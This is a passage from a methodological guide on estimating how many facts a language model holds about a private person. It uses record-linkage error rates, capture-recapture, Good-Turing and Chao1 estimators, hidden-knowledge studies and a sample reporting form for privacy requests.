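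Tests of what a neuron represents can also be one-sided. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. A test that checks only whether it responds to dogs would give "dog" a perfect score as its description. Similarly, a neuron that responds to every novelist would look like a neuron for Müller to anyone who tested it only on texts about her. The researchers compared 18 ways of scoring descriptions and found that only five could reliably tell a correct description from one that was too narrow or too broad, including the F1 score and the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept. Investigators labeling neurons should use one of these five and test each neuron on texts about many other people.

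Some cases will stay uncertain even after a careful check. *Using linkage to assess coverage of population estimates* describes linking British administrative data to the 2021 census. Reviewers could not always tell whether two records matched, so the paper gives recall as a range of 99.1% to 99.7%. The range would probably be much wider for facts about a person, but reporting it is more honest than reporting a single figure that depends on how the reviewer settled the doubtful cases.

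### Scarce and unreliable labels

An investigator may have very few confirmed items about a private individual. With 30 items, a measured *m* of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Estimating *u* is easier because almost any randomly chosen candidate is about something else.

Human labels also contain errors, which matter most when true items are rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found that online workers were wrong about 13% of the time when they judged whether an image contained a concept. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are true, workers with that error rate would approve about 9 of them and about 129 of the other 990.

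Combining several workers' answers helps, and the calculation resembles the one for match weights. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same number. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, three "yes" votes out of three give a 75% chance that the item is true, while two out of three give only 6%. A majority vote would accept the item in both cases. The formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently, but several people may misread the same ambiguous name.

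The same study reduced labelling costs about thirtyfold by choosing images that were likely to be informative instead of sampling evenly. This would matter even more here. In the worked example, if the investigator copied the ONS and checked 800 of the rejected candidates at random, the sample would contain only about one true item, which is too few for a useful estimate. The 93 rejected candidates with an exact name and no other support would contain between five and six true items, almost half of everything the rule missed. The investigator could therefore sample heavily near the threshold and lightly elsewhere, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

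A language model could produce the labels more cheaply, and some linkage software already works this way, according to *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*. But the labelling model may make the same mistakes as the search. If it fails to recognise a name in another script, it will reject the same item that the search wrongly rejected, and the estimated miss rate will be too low.

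### Calibration on entities with known training data

The best test of the proposal would be to use it where the right answers are known. LMEnt, with its labelled Wikipedia passages and the models trained on them, would suit such a test. An experiment could work like this:

1. Choose several hundred entities, including some with namesakes, some with aliases in other scripts and some that appear in only a few passages.
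2. Search the model for facts about each entity exactly as in a real case, and save every candidate, including the rejected ones.
3. Use the labelled passages to decide which candidates really concern the entity.
4. Estimate *m* and *u* on half of the entities, and use them to predict the false and missed matches for the other half.
5. Compare the predictions with the actual errors, separately for rare entities and for those with namesakes.

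If the method predicts a miss rate of 12% and the actual rate is 30%, the method is not ready for a real request. The experiment would also show whether treating name and context as one field improves the predictions.

The passages can confirm who a fact is about, but not which neurons the model uses to recall it. To test a search for those neurons, researchers could train a new fact into chosen weights while holding the others fixed, then check whether the search finds those weights. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes an existing benchmark, INJ, that tests localisation methods against a known answer. However, a fact placed in a few chosen weights may be easier to find than one learned in ordinary training.

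Calibration will give misleading error rates if the test entities differ too much from the person who made the request. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* reports that more popular entities are more likely to have a neuron that reliably controls recall. Suppose the suppression test works for 60% of true items about famous people but only 20% of those about a private individual. If the provider calibrated a rule on the famous people, it would report a miss rate of 12.4%, but the rule would miss 22.8% of the private individual's items. The test set should therefore consist mainly of people who appear in the training data about as rarely as the person who made the request.

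## Estimate what no probe has found

A miss rate from record linkage covers only the facts that became candidates. Suppose the candidates include 100 true facts about Mia Müller and the investigator wrongly rejects 12 of them. The miss rate is 12% whether the model holds 100 facts about her or 200. If it holds 200, the search has missed 112 of them, because another 100 never became candidates.

An investigator can estimate how many facts no probe has found by comparing the results of several probes. A probe here is any method of extracting facts from a model, such as CONFS or questions from a fixed list of relations.

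### Compare two searches

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This is capture–recapture, and two probes can serve as the two catches. Suppose one probe finds 60 facts, a second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second probe found half of the first probe's facts. If it also finds half of all the facts, its 50 must come from a total of 100. In general, for lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ facts with *m* in common,

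estimated total = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists contain 80 different facts, so about 20 remain. The size of the overlap depends partly on chance. An approximate standard error is

√[(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))]

which is 7.8 here. The 95% interval for the total therefore runs from about 85 to 115, leaving 5 to 35 facts to find.

The formula makes three assumptions that don't fully hold for language models: the facts are about equally easy to find, the probes work independently, and the investigator can tell when two items state the same fact.

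### When both probes favour the same facts

Suppose a model holds 50 prominent facts about someone and 100 obscure ones. Each of two probes finds 80% of the prominent facts and 10% of the obscure ones.

| Facts | Held by the model | Found by each probe | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Obscure | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 150 | 50 | 33 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 33 = 76. The lists contain 67 different facts, so only nine seem to remain unfound, when the true number is 83. The formula gives the right totals of 50 and 100 when applied to each row separately. But only one obscure fact is on both lists, so in practice an estimate for that row would be little more than a guess.

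*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that capture–recapture greatly underestimated how much text models had memorised word for word, because models produce some memorised passages far more readily than others.

The same paper has data from two quite different probes of GPT-Neo 6B, an older open model. The first gave the model the text preceding each of 16,647 training passages, and the model completed 5,010 of them. In the second, the model generated several hundred billion tokens from other prompts, and 2,417 of the passages appeared in the output. Both probes found 1,799 of the same passages. The formula gives an estimated total of 6,731, compared with the 5,628 found by at least one probe. Passages that occurred many times in the training data were easier to find with either probe, so the estimate is probably too low.

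In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) ran the same probe ten times. They asked GPT-4.1-mini for triples about ancient Babylon, then about each entity named in the answers, until no new entities appeared. Each run found about 1,670 entities, but two runs typically shared only a third of their combined entities. The overlap score was 0.51 for the entities with the most information in Wikidata and 0.22 for those missing from it.

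One run gave 14 triples about King Hammurabi, and another gave 40 that included all 14. The formula gives 14 × 40 / 14 = 40, which would mean no triples are missing. Two runs gave the same seven triples about the Celestial Bull, and the other eight runs gave none.

A second probe should therefore differ from the first in more than its random settings. When Giordano and Razniewski changed the starting entity or the randomness of the sampling, the share of entities with a close match in another run stayed at 57–58%. When they changed the language, it fell to 22%, partly because names are hard to match across languages.

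Probes can also differ too much. If one finds mainly career facts and the other mainly family facts, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. With 20 shared facts instead of 30, the first example would give a total of 150.

### How false matches distort the estimate

The next table starts from the same lists of 60 and 50 facts and introduces one error at a time.

| Error | Items on each list | On both | Estimated total | Estimated remainder |
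|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 and 50 | 30 | 100 | 20 |
| Ten false matches on each list, all different | 70 and 60 | 30 | 140 | 40 |
| The same ten false matches on both lists | 70 and 60 | 40 | 105 | 15 |
| Five shared facts not recognised as the same | 60 and 50 | 25 | 120 | 35 |

Details the model invents at random tend to differ between lists, which makes the search look less complete than it is. Facts about a well-known namesake are likely to appear on both lists, which makes the search look more complete than it is. Before calculating anything, the investigator should remove false matches and check whether any item found on only one list appears on the other in different words. In Giordano and Razniewski's data, 152 of the 1,060 entities that exact matching found in only one run had a close match in the other.

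### Estimates from facts seen once or twice

An investigator with only one probe can run it many times and count how often each fact appears. Facts that appear only once suggest that others just as rare have not appeared yet. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) says that I. J. Good published this idea in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

Let *n* be the number of sampled statements, *S* the number of different facts in them, *f*₁ the number of facts seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the chance that the next statement gives a new fact, is

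missing mass ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

For example, if 200 statements contain 60 different facts, 18 of them seen once, the estimated missing mass is 9%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) bounds the error of this estimate for any underlying probabilities. With 95% confidence, the error is at most 36 percentage points for 200 statements and 5 points for 10,000. The usual error is probably much smaller, but 200 statements are too few to guarantee that.

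The missing mass is a probability, and does not give the number of missing facts. A 9% chance of something new could come from nine facts that each have a 1% chance of appearing, or from 900 that each have a 0.01% chance. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a simple conversion, *Sn* / (*n* − *f*₁), which gives 66 facts here. It has no value at all if every statement is different. The Chao1 estimate uses the facts seen twice as well:

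estimated total = *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

If nine facts appeared twice, the estimate is 60 + 324/18 = 78. Chao1 estimates a lower bound, because the model could contain many more facts that are too rare to appear in the sample. In the first example, two probes together found 80 facts, more than the 78 estimated from one of them alone.

These formulas treat the statements as independent draws. A model that lists 20 facts in one response avoids repeating itself, so those facts aren't independent, and asking for one fact per response is safer. *Scalable Extraction* found that extrapolating with Good–Turing gave better lower bounds on memorised text than Chao1, but still underestimated the amount for GPT-Neo 6B.

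### The seen-knowledge ratio

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies a more elaborate version to nine language models. The method, KnowSum, asks a model the same question many times, discards answers that fail a check against outside sources, groups answers that mean the same thing, and counts how often each group appears. It then predicts how many new items would appear in *t* times as many further answers.

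For *t* = 1, the basic prediction is *f*₁ − *f*₂ + *f*₃ − *f*₄ and so on, where *f*ₛ is the number of items seen exactly *s* times. For larger *t*, each term gains a factor of *tˢ*. At *t* = 100, that multiplies *f*₂ by 10,000, and small accidents in the counts swamp the result. KnowSum therefore uses a smoothed Good–Turing estimator, which shrinks the later terms:

unseen = Σ −(−*t*)ˢ · Pr(*B* ≥ *s*) · *f*ₛ, for *s* = 1 to *k*

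Here *B* is the number of successes in *k* trials that each succeed with probability 1/(*t* + 1). The researchers set *t* to 100 and chose *k* from 6, 8 and 10. The seen-knowledge ratio is the number of items seen divided by the sum of the number seen and the number predicted.

The main test used 30,000 prompts for 20 mathematical theorems each and 3,000 prompts for 50 human diseases each. The table gives results for five of the models.

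| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Ratio | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 | 589 | 1,096 | 0.54 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 | 523 | 706 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 0.38 | 763 | 763 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 | 298 | 306 | 0.97 |

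ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o but had a lower estimated total, because fewer of its answers were rare. Qwen's ratio of 1.00 for diseases could easily mislead a provider. It means this prompt was unlikely to produce more diseases from Qwen, which is weak evidence that the model has learned only 763.

Li and colleagues also applied KnowSum to biomedical search and question answering, and to open-ended requests such as inventing a dream job. Most ratios were 0.2 to 0.3 for search, 0.10 to 0.15 for question answering, and around 0.23 for the open-ended requests.

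The question-answering figures are somewhat suspect because the choice of *k* largely determines the estimate when hardly any keywords repeat. Mistral-7B's answers covered 630 medical keywords, and the estimated total was 6,596. The formula gives that number if every keyword appeared exactly once and *k* is 10. With *k* set to 6, the same data would give 4,281.

The researchers tested their method by hiding half, two thirds or three quarters of the theorem responses and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times the size of the visible part, while the published totals extrapolate to 100 times the sample size. Clearer prompts and more random sampling also raised the estimated totals, so the totals depend on the prompt and the sampling as well as the model.

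KnowSum's check against outside sources would discard false statements about a person, but those belong on the list too. For personal data, a statement should instead pass the check if it concerns the person and the model repeats it.

### Articulation bounds and the choice of sampler

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* shows how much such totals can depend on the search. It studies how well one language model can convey a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, to another in words. An articulation upper bound is how well the concept could be conveyed with the best possible message and models of unlimited capacity. Of 1,270 concepts, 321 had already reached the paper's threshold, 884 were still improving with more capable models, and 65 levelled off below the threshold.

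These bounds concern concepts, not facts about a person. To find the best message, the researchers used Chao1 to estimate how many useful fragments of instruction their search had missed. For one question-answering benchmark, the estimated total was 337 fragments. Leaving out one run at a time gave estimates between 159 and 498. When a stronger model proposed the fragments, the estimate rose to 1,061.

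The rule for deciding whether two fragments match mattered just as much. Under a strict rule, nearly every fragment counted as new and the total appeared to have no limit, but under a looser rule the totals levelled off at about 191 for one benchmark and 550 for another. An investigator should choose the matching rule before counting and also report the result under at least one other rule.

The paper also tested its estimates of the best achievable score. Only 5% of later results should exceed a ceiling meant to hold 95% of the time, but 27% exceeded the simplest version. On four of five benchmarks, fragments found only once were more useful on average than those found three or more times. Rarely found items may also matter more in a privacy request.

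### Facts that the probes cannot draw out

If a fact has a probability *p* of appearing in each sampled answer, its chance of appearing at least once in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 in 100,000, a thousand answers have about a 1% chance of revealing the fact. When *p* is zero, the fact never appears, so the estimates would be the same whether the model held no such facts or a thousand. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which extracted 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini, accordingly describes such methods as giving lower bounds on what a model knows.

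In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that this gap exists. They asked versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B roughly 1,700 questions, each about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer by hand if the model had not produced it.

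The researchers then scored every answer and measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one. External scores used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether an answer was correct. The internal score came from a simple classifier trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge when the internal score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more often than any external score does.

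In one example, Gemma was asked to name the manufacturer of the Volvo B58, a bus. It gave a probability of 76% to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The two correct and four incorrect answers formed eight correct-incorrect pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the model's own true-or-false judgement ranked five, and the classifier ranked all eight.

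The classifier outperformed the best external score by 40% on average, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

The models are small and old, and the questions covered only four relations. The hand-added answer was also the only candidate the model had not generated, so a repeat of the test should include hand-added wrong answers as a control. Still, a fact that does not appear in 1,000 sampled answers to a direct question would almost certainly be missing from an open-ended list.

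Newer models hold more facts but still fail to express some of them. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could not reliably recall 11–12% of facts even when allowed to reason first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro held 94.5% of facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from popular ones, but without reasoning it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it held, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. The researchers suggest that models may express hidden knowledge in the right context, so one probe may find a fact that another misses.

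The investigator can test for this with a list of facts made without the model. Suppose Müller supplies 40 facts about herself, and a ranking or continuation test indicates that the model holds 30 of them. If the earlier probes found 21 of those 30, they captured 70%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 83%. Dividing the 80 facts already found by that share suggests a total of about 114, with a range from 96 to 154. This check does not cover statements the model has made up, because Müller cannot list falsehoods she has never heard.

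### A form for reporting the estimate

A provider could report the result to Müller in a form like this, which uses the invented figures above:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, sampling settings and dates of the search |
| Probes | A: open requests for facts, 200 statements. B: questions on a fixed list of relations. Both in German and English |
| Facts found | A found 60, B found 50, and 30 were on both lists, making 80 different facts |
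| Matching rule | Two statements count as one fact if they give the same relation and value |
| Estimated remainder from overlap | 20 (95% interval 5 to 35) |
| Estimated remainder from Müller's list | 34 (95% interval 16 to 74) |
| Assumptions | The probes are independent, all facts are equally easy to find, and no false matches remain |
| Likely direction of error | Too low, because both probes favour prominent facts |
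| Not covered | Facts that none of these tests could draw out, other languages, and falsehoods that appear only in contexts nobody tried |

The intervals account for chance but not for wrong assumptions, so the provider should report both estimates rather than their average. If the estimated remainder is zero, as it would be for the two Hammurabi runs, the provider should write on the form that these probes are unlikely to find more, not that the list is complete.
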